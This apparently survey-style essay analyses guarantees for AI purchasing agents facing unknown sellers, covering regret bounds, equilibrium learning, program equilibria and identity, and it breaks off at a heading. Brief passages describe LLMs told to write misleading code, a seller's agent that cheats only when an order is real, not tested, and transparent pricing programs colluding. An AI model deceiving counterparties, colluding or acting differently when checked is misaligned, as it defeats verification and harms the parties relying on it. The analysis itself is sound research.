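Low swap regret is a reasonable default for an agent that knows nothing about its counterparty's aims. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with low swap regret earns less than one playing grim trigger against a partner with the usual payoffs, but more against a partner who prefers to cooperate whatever the agent does.

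### Choosing an algorithm for a known range of counterparties

*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* studies which algorithm is best for a learner that knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's. The learner has a list of the optimizer's possible payoffs, called types, and knows the probability α_i of each type i. The learner commits to an algorithm. The optimizer knows this algorithm and its own type, and plays whatever earns it the most.

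If the algorithm must have sublinear external regret, the best one comes from a linear program. For each type i, the program looks for frequencies φ_i that this type will choose from the menu:

$$\max\sum_i\alpha_i\,u_L(\varphi_i)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \varphi_i \text{ has no external regret},\quad u_i(\varphi_i)\ge u_i(\varphi_j)\text{ for all } j,\quad u_i(\varphi_i)\ge V_i.$$

Here u_L is the learner's payoff, u_i is type i's payoff and V_i is type i's Stackelberg value. The second condition ensures that no type prefers another type's item. The program includes the third condition because every type can get its Stackelberg value from the part of the menu that all these algorithms share. With 10 actions per player and 20 types, the program has 2,000 unknown frequencies, which an ordinary computer can handle. The resulting agent follows the item the optimizer chooses, and switches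 to an algorithm with low swap regret if the optimizer departs from it.

Dropping the requirement of low external regret can allow much higher rewards. Suppose the agent in the prisoner's dilemma is honest in 40% of rounds as long as its partner is always honest, and cheats forever once the partner cheats. A partner who knows this averages 1.2 per round by always being honest and 1 otherwise. If the partner is always honest, the agent averages 4.2, whereas no algorithm with low external regret averages more than 1 against such a partner. The agent's strategy works badly against a copy of itself, because each copy soon sees the other cheat, and both then average 1.

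The unrestricted problem is also harder to solve computationally. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can find a nearly optimal algorithm in polynomial time if either the number of types or the size of the game is fixed. They prove that one step of their method, deciding whether any algorithm can keep each type's payoff within a given limit, is NP-hard when both can grow. This doesn't prove that finding the best algorithm is NP-hard, but a fast method would have to avoid that step.

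They do avoid it when the aim is to maximise the learner's reward against the worst type on the list. The learner starts with an optimistic target for its average reward and plays so that no type can gain by refusing the outcomes that meet the target. If the optimizer's moves make this impossible, the learner lowers the target slightly and tries again. The learner needs only polynomial time per round, and its final average reward is within a chosen margin of the best achievable.

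### Applying the results to an unknown seller

The list of types is the hardest assumption to justify when the agent has never met the seller. The company would need to know what each type of seller gains from every outcome and how common each type is. If the seller's type isn't on the list, the algorithm from the linear program still has low external regret, but the seller isn't guaranteed to choose an item that is good for the agent. The unrestricted version doesn't even guarantee low external regret.

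If the agent doesn't know its opponent's type, it can't always make up for that by learning the type during play. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and others, 2024), as cited by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, shows that in some games with a distribution of possible opponents, no Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives the learner the average Stackelberg value it could expect if it knew which opponent it faced. One likely obstacle is that an opponent may gain by behaving like a different type. For example, a seller with low costs can refuse low prices as if its costs were high.

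A player can carry out this sort of deception with an ordinary learning agent. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who enter their preferences into such agents, which then play for them. In one example, two firms each have a unit cost of 0.5, and the market price falls as they produce more. If both enter their true costs, each earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If one instead enters 0.375, it earns about 0.031, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. Anyone who inferred that firm's cost from its agent's behaviour would get the wrong answer.

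The menu theorems also assume that both players see each other's exact probabilities in every round, whereas a purchasing agent sees only what arrives. The agent needs about 2,600 deliveries to distinguish a seller who ships inferior goods 10% of the time from one who does so 12% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. A seller can therefore depart slightly from an agreed pattern for a long time before the agent has good evidence of it.

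Menus describe only long-run averages, so the theorems don't limit losses over a few hundred orders. Even the simple swap-regret bound for ten actions takes about 46,000 rounds to fall to 0.05 per round, and the constant C may increase that number, which would favour the seller. The agent also gains from a well-designed menu only if the seller understands it. A seller that doesn't know the agent's algorithm, or is too impatient to work out the best response, may never choose the intended item.

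Finally, the agent must recognise the seller across rounds. A seller who can return under a new name loses little by breaking an agreed pattern, because the agent treats the seller as a newcomer and offers the same menu.

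## Guarantees when the counterparties learn too

A seller may be learning by trial and error, as the purchasing agent does, rather than planning against it. Each party's environment then changes as the others learn, so a guarantee has to describe their joint behaviour. Two results do this, though neither guarantees cooperation. If every party has sublinear external regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which can include wasteful outcomes. Bayesian learners come close to playing a Nash equilibrium if each assigns positive probability to how the others actually play, but such beliefs are hard to construct.

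### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution D over combinations of actions, one for each player, in which no player would gain on average by always playing one fixed action while the others went on as before:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[u_i(a)]\ge\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[u_i(b,a_{-i})]\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } b.$$

Suppose several learners play T rounds, and let D be the frequency of each combination of actions a. Player i's average external regret against action b is E_{a∼D}[u_i(b, a_{−i})] − E_{a∼D}[u_i(a)], where u_i is player i's payoff and a_{−i} is the other players' actions. If no player's average regret exceeds ε, no player could have gained more than ε per round by always playing one action while the others played as they did. As ε approaches zero, D approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but the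 players may keep changing their actions forever.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both players to cheat, because cheating always pays at least 1 more than honesty against the same move. In other games the condition excludes very little. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −2, and that each player can also pay a fee of 0.1 that buys nothing. If two players cycle through rock, paper and scissors, making the same move and paying the fee in every round, each averages −0.1. Playing any single move every time without the fee would have brought one draw, one loss and one win in every three rounds, for an average of −0.33, so neither player has external regret. The pattern is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both players waste the fee in every round.

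Learners with sublinear external regret can end up there. Each could follow the pattern as long as the other does, and switch to multiplicative weights after any departure from it. This rule has sublinear external regret against every opponent. A learner using only multiplicative weights would soon stop paying the fee, but this doesn't follow from the regret bound.

Low swap regret rules out the waste, because switching from "rock with the fee" to "paper without the fee" would turn those draws into wins. If every player has sublinear swap regret, the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain from any rule for replacing its actions with others.

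### Why simple rules miss Nash equilibrium

A correlated equilibrium may require players to coordinate their moves, as if by a shared signal, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player randomises independently. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) ask whether learners can reach Nash equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player adjusts based on its own payoffs and everyone's moves, but not on the others' payoffs. Most rules for dealing with strangers are uncoupled; for example, a purchasing agent can see a seller's price but not its profit.

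Their theorem concerns continuous time. Each player's mixed strategy x_i, which gives the probability of each of its actions, changes at a rate

$$\dot x_i=F_i(x;u_i),$$

where x is the list of everyone's current strategies and F_i is a smooth function. They also require that small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially. They describe games with a single Nash equilibrium for which no uncoupled rule meets these conditions and converges both in that game and in every game with nearly the same payoffs.

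One of their examples has three players who each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns a_i for choosing heads when the player it wants to differ from chooses tails, 1 for choosing tails when that player chooses heads, and 0 for a match. When a₁, a₂ and a₃ all equal 1, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2.

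If a₃ is instead 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, player 1's equilibrium probability rises to 0.51 to keep player 3 indifferent between heads and tails, while the other players' probabilities stay at 1/2. A rule that converges must leave player 1 at 0.51 in that game. But player 1 can't see a₃, so its rule must also leave it at 0.51 when a₃ is 1 and the equilibrium is 1/2. Thus, when player 1 alone drifts slightly from equilibrium, its rule doesn't push it back. The same is true of the other two players.

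Near an equilibrium, the process depends on a matrix that records how each player's rate of change responds to each player's strategy. Small deviations die out exponentially only if every eigenvalue of this matrix has a negative real part, which would make the sum of the eigenvalues negative. That sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which record how each player's rate of change responds to its own strategy. All three diagonal entries are zero, so the equilibrium can't be exponentially stable.

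The result doesn't cover every game. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in two-player zero-sum games, and in games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding dominated actions, such as the one-round prisoner's dilemma. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes a more elaborate rule, which anticipates the direction of change. It can lead to the equilibrium of one four-player game, but not to the same equilibrium of another. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) presents games in which no dynamic, in continuous or discrete time, has long-run behaviour that coincides with the set of Nash equilibria, even if the players know everybody's payoffs.

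Random search can succeed where smooth adjustment fails. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember only the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player randomises, whenever the game has one. For example, each player can repeat its action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Once the players play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there.

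With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the search takes roughly a million rounds to land on that equilibrium twice in a row. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some fixed margin of error, every uncoupled rule can need exponentially many rounds in the number of players to reach even an approximate equilibrium.

### Bayesian learners with a grain of truth

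Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players in an infinitely repeated game. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every action. It starts with a probability for each strategy the others might use over the whole game, updates these probabilities after each round, and always plays a strategy that maximises its expected discounted payoff given its current beliefs. Its beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

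If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, then with probability 1 their forecasts become accurate and their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small ε by changing strategy.

The proof starts from a simple inequality. If a player gives the others' true strategies a prior probability w, it gives every possible course of play at least w times its true probability. Each bad forecast lowers the believed probability of what happens, relative to its true probability, by some factor on average. The forecasts can't stay bad, since these factors would eventually push the ratio below w. When each opponent's move is a choice between two actions and there is one opponent, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast is wrong by more than d is at most

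$$\frac{\ln(1/w)}{2d^2}.$$

If w is 0.1% and d is 0.1, this is about 345 rounds, though these need not be the first rounds played. Once the forecasts are accurate, each player chooses a best response to what the others are actually doing, so play is close to an equilibrium.

The forecasts become accurate only for the play that occurs. A buyer who never orders from a seller because they expect fraud gets no evidence about the seller's honesty. The theorem therefore guarantees that the play resembles that of an approximate equilibrium, but not that the players' full strategies form one. It also requires every player to see every action, which a purchasing agent can't do.

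Small sets of strategies can satisfy the condition. One example in the prisoner's dilemma is the set of strategies that cooperate until a planned round or until the partner defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. The set also includes grim trigger, which defects only after the partner does. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to its partner using each of these strategies, one of them is a best response. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that adding tit-for-tat breaks this property. A player who thinks its partner may be playing tit-for-tat might defect and then try cooperating again to restore mutual cooperation, which no strategy in the set does.

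### The conflict between predicting and optimizing

Adding the missing best response doesn't solve the problem. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain that when a player adds its partner's strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and so does its own best response. The partner then has to add that new response, which changes the partner's best response in turn. A solution needs a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the set.

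Matching pennies shows how hard this is. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both show heads with probability 1/2. Suppose each player cares only about the current round, believes that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability, and initially considers all probabilities equally likely. After seeing the second player show heads in 6 of 10 rounds, the first estimates the chance of heads at 7/12 and therefore shows heads for certain. Each player expects the other to randomise, but the other actually follows a deterministic rule, which those beliefs exclude.

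John Nachbar turned this difficulty into a general theorem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as showing that no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once in repeated games such as matching pennies.

- Every player learns to predict the others.
- The set contains simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the names of the actions exchanged.
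- For each randomised strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that picks only actions to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response in the set.

To see the conflict, suppose the first player's best response is a deterministic rule. Exchanging heads and tails in that rule gives the second player a strategy that wins every round. By the second condition this strategy is in the set, so the first player should learn to predict it. But then the first player would start winning, which contradicts the second player winning every round. The small set of strategies above doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is always the better action in a single round.

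Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) reaches a similar conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs. It starts with a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium gives each action positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff is changed by a small amount drawn from a continuous distribution, and each player learns only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational given their forecasts, may discount future payoffs by any positive amount, and learn only from observed actions. If the changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other's behavior, and play doesn't come close to Nash equilibrium.

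The main obstacle is that a rational player randomises only when its actions have exactly equal value. Suppose the second player earns 1.003 for showing tails against heads, 0.998 for heads against tails, and −1 for a match. If it cares only about the current round, its two actions have equal value only when it forecasts heads with probability 1.998/4.001, or about 0.49938. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so its learning rule can produce at most that many forecasts. The chance that randomly drawn payoffs fit one of them exactly is zero. So neither player randomises, and two players who don't randomise can't both predict each other, because whoever is about to lose would switch. Foster and Young show that players who look ahead can't both predict each other either, although the argument is much longer.

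The conflict eases if players need only choose nearly best responses. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, also by Foster and Young, players hold a hypothesis about their opponents, often test it against recent actions, and adopt a new one when it fails. Hart and Mas-Colell report that play is then close to Nash equilibrium most of the time, but moves away from it infinitely often. Even players who choose exact best responses can look as if they have reached equilibrium. In standard matching pennies, players who use past frequencies as forecasts eventually show heads about half the time, although they may never predict each other's next move.

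### Reflective oracles

Two players who try to predict each other by running each other's programs never finish, because each program has to run the other first. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoid this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers whether a program T, given an input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. It also determines how to treat programs that might never finish. T may consult the same oracle, even about itself.

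Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, it is wrong because the program never outputs 1. If it always answers no, it is wrong because the program always outputs 1. The only consistent choice is to answer yes half the time, which makes the program output 1 with probability exactly 1/2. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this kind for all programs at once, meaning that its answers remain correct when programs act on them.

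The strategies in this theory are all those that a program with coin tosses and access to the oracle can compute. They include every ordinary computable strategy, and also best responses to beliefs about the whole set. To choose between actions A and B, an agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\left[1+V(A)-V(B)\right],$$

where V is an action's expected value on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. Yes means that A is better and no means that B is. If they are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and the agent randomises with it.

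Since the strategies form a countable list, a player can give each one positive probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that Bayesian players with such beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game whose rules they know. They add that the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove this version of the result. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing heads with probability close to 1/2.

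This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. The set violates Nachbar's third condition, because it contains a randomised strategy that no deterministic strategy in the set can follow. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply, because payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

If the players don't know the game either, a Bayesian agent may stop exploring too early and never learn to play well, even if its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, which keeps exploring. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response goes to 1. This holds even if they start without knowing that other players exist. As with asymptotic optimality, though, a player can meet this standard despite past disasters.

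No computer can run these strategies exactly. Leike and colleagues prove only that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers. Whether a given program ever stops is also limit-computable. One can run the program and answer "no" until it stops, then "yes". The answer is eventually right, but someone who still sees "no" can't tell whether it is final. Similarly, an operator could stop approximating the oracle at any time and use the current answer, but wouldn't know how accurate it was. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the time needed to make a single good decision, let alone to reach equilibrium.

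All players must also use the same oracle, although many different oracles are consistent. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, and suggest it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single agent. Strangers in an open market have no obvious way to agree on an oracle. Kosoy and Pathak object that a natural form of the grain of truth problem remains open.

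### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues propose "embedded" agents, which predict their own actions as well as their environment. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

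Suppose an agent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma assigns probability s to its partner making the same choice it does. Its expected payoff is then 3s for honesty and s + 5(1 − s) for cheating, so it chooses honesty when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the partner is an exact copy of the agent, s is 1. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's, and cheating earns 2 more if the partner is honest and 1 more if the partner cheats.

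Meulemans and colleagues prove that if embedded agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents' play converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response under its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. To satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, they construct a "reflective universal inductor", a prediction method that can consistently predict agents who use the same method and is an alternative to reflective oracles. The inductor gives simple universes higher prior probability. A universe with similar agents has a shorter description, so an agent using the inductor starts out expecting some similarity between itself and the others.

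The new equilibrium is weaker than Nash equilibrium in a way that matters when dealing with strangers. An agent that is always honest because it expects its partner to mirror its choices may never learn what would have happened if it had cheated. A seller can also mirror the agent's honesty until the largest order arrives and then cheat.

### Equilibria without cooperation

Constant cheating is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so convergence to Nash equilibrium guarantees the agent only the maxmin value of 1 per round. The agent could have secured that value without assuming anything about its partner.

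A small difference in initial beliefs can determine which equilibrium Bayesian players reach. Suppose again that each player is honest until a planned round, or until its partner cheats, and cheats from then on. Both players have a discount factor of 0.9. Each assigns probability q to its partner planning to start cheating in round 2, almost all the remaining probability to its partner never planning to start, and tiny probabilities to all other plans.

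Cheating in round 1 brings a total discounted payoff of 5 + 9 = 14. Staying honest until the partner cheats brings 30 if the partner never plans to start, and 3 + 0 + 8.1 = 11.1 if it starts in round 2. Honesty is therefore better when

$$11.1q+30(1-q)>14,$$

which means when q is below about 85%.

| Agent's q | Partner's q | What happens | Long-run payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Both stay honest | 3 each |
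| 90% | 90% | Both cheat from round 1 | 1 each |
| 80% | 90% | Partner cheats in round 1, then both cheat | 1 each |

In all three cases the beliefs contain a grain of truth and the players reach an equilibrium. A company can give its own agent a more trusting prior, but this doesn't help if the seller's agent expects to be cheated.

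## Guarantees that rest on checking a counterparty's program or identity

Verification can replace a player's expectations about its counterparty with evidence. If each player can read the other's program, mutual honesty can be an equilibrium even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Honesty can also be an equilibrium when players can only recognise each other on meeting again, provided that both care enough about the future and new identities are hard to obtain. Shared rules can also make good outcomes provable, but only if everyone present follows them.

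### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces such games back to the 1980s.

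The simplest example is a program that is honest if the other program is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. Two copies earn 3 each. A player who submits a different program is cheated and earns at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each gets at least its maxmin value. In one equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent is always honest and its partner is honest 60% of the time, which gives the agent 1.8 and the partner 3.8. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, so being able to read code makes mutual honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it.

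Copy-checking is also fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan (2026) in episode *49* of the AXRP podcast, points out that one extra space in one program's code would make the two programs cheat each other. Companies that write their agents independently would have to agree on every character. He adds that researchers generally want equilibria that survive such differences but haven't formally defined this kind of robustness.

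### Honesty based on proof

A program can instead check what the other program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will be honest towards it. This program is honest if it finds a proof and cheats otherwise. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the program is never honest with a partner that cheats it, so nobody can exploit it.

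When two such programs interact, both searches succeed and both programs are honest, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement that both programs are honest. If P has a proof, each program can find a proof that its partner is honest, and its own code then makes it honest. So if P has a proof, P is true. This implication can be proved within the proof system from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem P can be proved there too. Each program then finds the proof it needs.

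The argument depends on what the programs do, so they can be written in different programming languages and use different proof systems, within limits. However, the programs of Barasz and colleagues search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. Two such programs are honest with each other if k is large enough, and cheat if k is too small for any useful proof.

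The outcome also depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. A more trusting program is honest unless it finds a proof that its partner will cheat. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that this program loses to the cautious one for every k. Swapping the words "honest" and "cheat" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. Nobody can exploit the cautious program, so it must be the one that cheats, and it earns 5 while the trusting program earns 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

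Even the cautious program misses some reward, because it is honest with a partner who is always honest, and earns 3 where cheating would earn 5. Barasz and colleagues correct this with a program that is honest only if it can also prove that its partner would cheat a program that always cheats. This new program is still honest with copies of itself.

### Honesty based on simulation

Proofs are unnecessary if the agent can run the other program. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) describes a program that simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's action. To avoid endless mutual simulation, the program skips the simulation with a small probability ε and is simply honest. This resembles tit-for-tat, except that the program copies the partner's simulated action instead of its action in the previous round.

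When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops with probability ε at every step. With ε equal to 0.05, the average chain has 1/0.05 = 20 program runs, counting the real one, and fewer than 1% of chains are longer than 100 runs. The run that stops the chain is honest, and every earlier run copies it, so both players are honest.

A constant cheater gains only when the agent is honest outright, so it earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, instead of the 3 it would get by being honest. A counterparty can also cheat at random. If it is honest with probability p, independently in each run, it earns

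$$1+4\varepsilon+(3-5\varepsilon)p-(1-\varepsilon)p^2.$$

The agent itself earns 1 − ε + 3p − (1 − ε)p², which is never below 1 − ε. The table shows both averages for ε = 0.05.

| Counterparty's chance of being honest | Counterparty earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| 50% | 2.34 | 2.21 |
| 0% | 1.2 | 0.95 |

The agent is therefore guaranteed 0.95 against any program that is certain to finish, slightly less than the maxmin value of 1, and it gives a self-interested partner a reason to be honest. A smaller ε reduces the loss to cheaters but lengthens the simulations. In this game, a partner profits from occasional cheating if ε is above 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a game in which cheating an honest partner yields 4 instead of 5.

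The same note shows that the simulating program and the cautious proof-searching program are honest with each other, so two companies could choose different methods and still cooperate. The copy-checker cheats both programs, and they cheat it in return, except that the simulating program is occasionally honest outright.

Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, each run starts 1.9 more on average, so there are about 600 runs at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having a program set at the start how many levels to simulate. It then controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that each simulates fewer levels. If the programs also store results instead of repeating the same simulation, the expected running time is finite.

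If these programs share a source of random numbers, they can support any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. Without a shared source, some of Tennenholtz's equilibria cannot be supported by any simulation-based program.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. One pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The program is designed so that an opponent's simulations either all show the defection or all miss it. Each opponent has its own random numbers, so it misses the defection a quarter of the time. The defector averages more than 10.6 pieces, however the others punish a defection they detect.

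### What the agent has to verify

All these results assume that each player can read the other's code, that this code is what actually runs, and that there is enough computing power to analyse it.

Published code guarantees little if a seller can run something else. Duclaux and colleagues formalise this by giving each program only partial information about its opponent. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it submits and any action it wants, another program would take that action and look the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria without randomisation have the same outcomes as those of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

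Duclaux and colleagues note that behavioural tests have the same weakness, because they deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from real use. The purchasing agent could rule out a substitution by relying on a third party that runs both programs, or on hardware that signs a record of the software it has loaded. The guarantee then depends on that third party or the hardware's manufacturer. Smart contracts, which are programs that a blockchain network runs as published, don't rely on a single operator, but they can't check whether a parcel contains the right goods.

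The computing requirement is hardest to meet for proofs. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 characters, far too many to try. Critch's theorem establishes that some sufficient k exists, but this doesn't make the search practical. Automated tools can help in simple cases, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes software by Duclaux and colleagues that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. A seller could also supply the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

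Transparency can also hurt the purchasing agent. If two sellers can read each other's pricing programs, the same theorems apply to them, and each can keep its prices high on condition that the other does. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion. In their experiments, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when programs were given more information about each other.

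### Why a language model's weights are not a readable strategy

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets. A seller could publish all of them without giving the buyer a usable description of what the seller's agent will do. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. The agent's actions also depend on its instructions, the history in its context, its tools and the random choice of each word, so the weights are only part of its policy.

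Simulating an agent doesn't require understanding the model's weights, but it does require all the agent's other parts. A buyer who simulates the model with different instructions learns about a different agent. A seller's agent with live access to its order system could also check whether an order is real, and cheat only if it is.

A language model can also write its strategy as a short program that acts on its behalf. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each strategy would stay honest for ten rounds against an always-honest partner. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly about 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% after the researchers replaced all the names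 in the code with meaningless strings. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) likewise uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, in place of formal proofs. Suppose an agent in a single round is honest exactly when a model predicts that its partner's program is honest, and the model is wrong about 12% of honest programs and 12% of dishonest ones. A cheater then earns 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48, and an honest partner earns 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, so honesty still earns more. But this assumes that errors are random. A cheater can try many versions of its program until it finds one that the model misreads, and then earn 5 every time.

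In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, models instructed to deceive their opponents wrote misleading code but gained little from it. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't bound what a determined seller could achieve. A plain-language promise is even weaker, because nothing forces a language-model agent to keep it.

### Recognising a counterparty that returns

If the agent can't inspect its partner's program, it may still be able to recognise the partner in later rounds and punish it for cheating. Suppose the agent plays grim trigger and the partner has a discount factor γ. An honest partner earns 3 in every round. One that cheats earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Honesty pays if

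$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\ge 5+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be another round. A seller who thinks the company has only a 40% chance of ordering again has a γ of at most 0.4, so the threat of losing future orders isn't enough. The result also assumes that the seller knows about the punishment and acts in its own interest.

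A cheater who can return under a new name avoids the punishment altogether. If the agent gives every newcomer a fresh start, the cheater earns 5 in every round, or 50 in total with γ equal to 0.9. Now suppose each new name costs a fee F. Cheating gains 2 in the current round, and the fee for a new name is due in the next, so honesty pays if

$$2\le\gamma F,\qquad\text{or}\qquad F\ge\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

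With γ = 0.9, the fee must be at least about 2.2. The condition γ ≥ 0.5 still applies, because the cheater could also keep its old name and accept the punishment.

In general, the fee must be at least the gain from cheating divided by γ. A seller could evade the earlier €500 limit on undelivered goods by opening a new account, but a fee of about €556 per account would remove the incentive if γ is 0.9. If the company raises the limit to €5,000 for a trusted seller, the fee or deposit must also rise tenfold.

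### Cheap names and false identities

If there is no fee, the agent can make newcomers earn its trust. Suppose both players cheat for the first two rounds after a new name appears and are honest from then on. A partner who cheats later and returns under a new name gains 2 immediately, but then earns 1 instead of 3 in each of the next two rounds. With γ equal to 0.9, the discounted loss is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.42, so the partner does better by staying honest. With only one round of distrust, the loss would be 1.8, which is less than the gain from cheating.

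The drawback is that in each of the first two rounds, an honest newcomer loses 2 and so does its partner. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick concluded that some distrust of newcomers is largely unavoidable when new names are free. They considered entry fees and irreplaceable names as alternatives. A fee is less wasteful than a period of mutual cheating because someone else receives the money.

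One party can also use several names at once. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002 and argued that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, it is practically always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A fraudulent seller might create ten "customers" who praise its deliveries. If each identity costs €556, requiring ten references deters frauds worth less than €5,560 but not larger ones. A guarantee based on reputation therefore needs an upper limit on the number of identities an attacker can afford.

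Punishment across a market also requires buyers to share accurate records of who cheated. Otherwise a seller can cheat each buyer once under the same name.

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps, so a company entering an open environment can't assume that its counterparties share a form of identification. Even a good standard would solve only part of the problem. A digital signature can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but it can't show that the holder has only one key or that the same program is still behind the name. A seller can replace its agent and keep its reputation. To make punishment effective, the identity should belong to a person or company that can't easily acquire another one.

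### Rules that everyone follows

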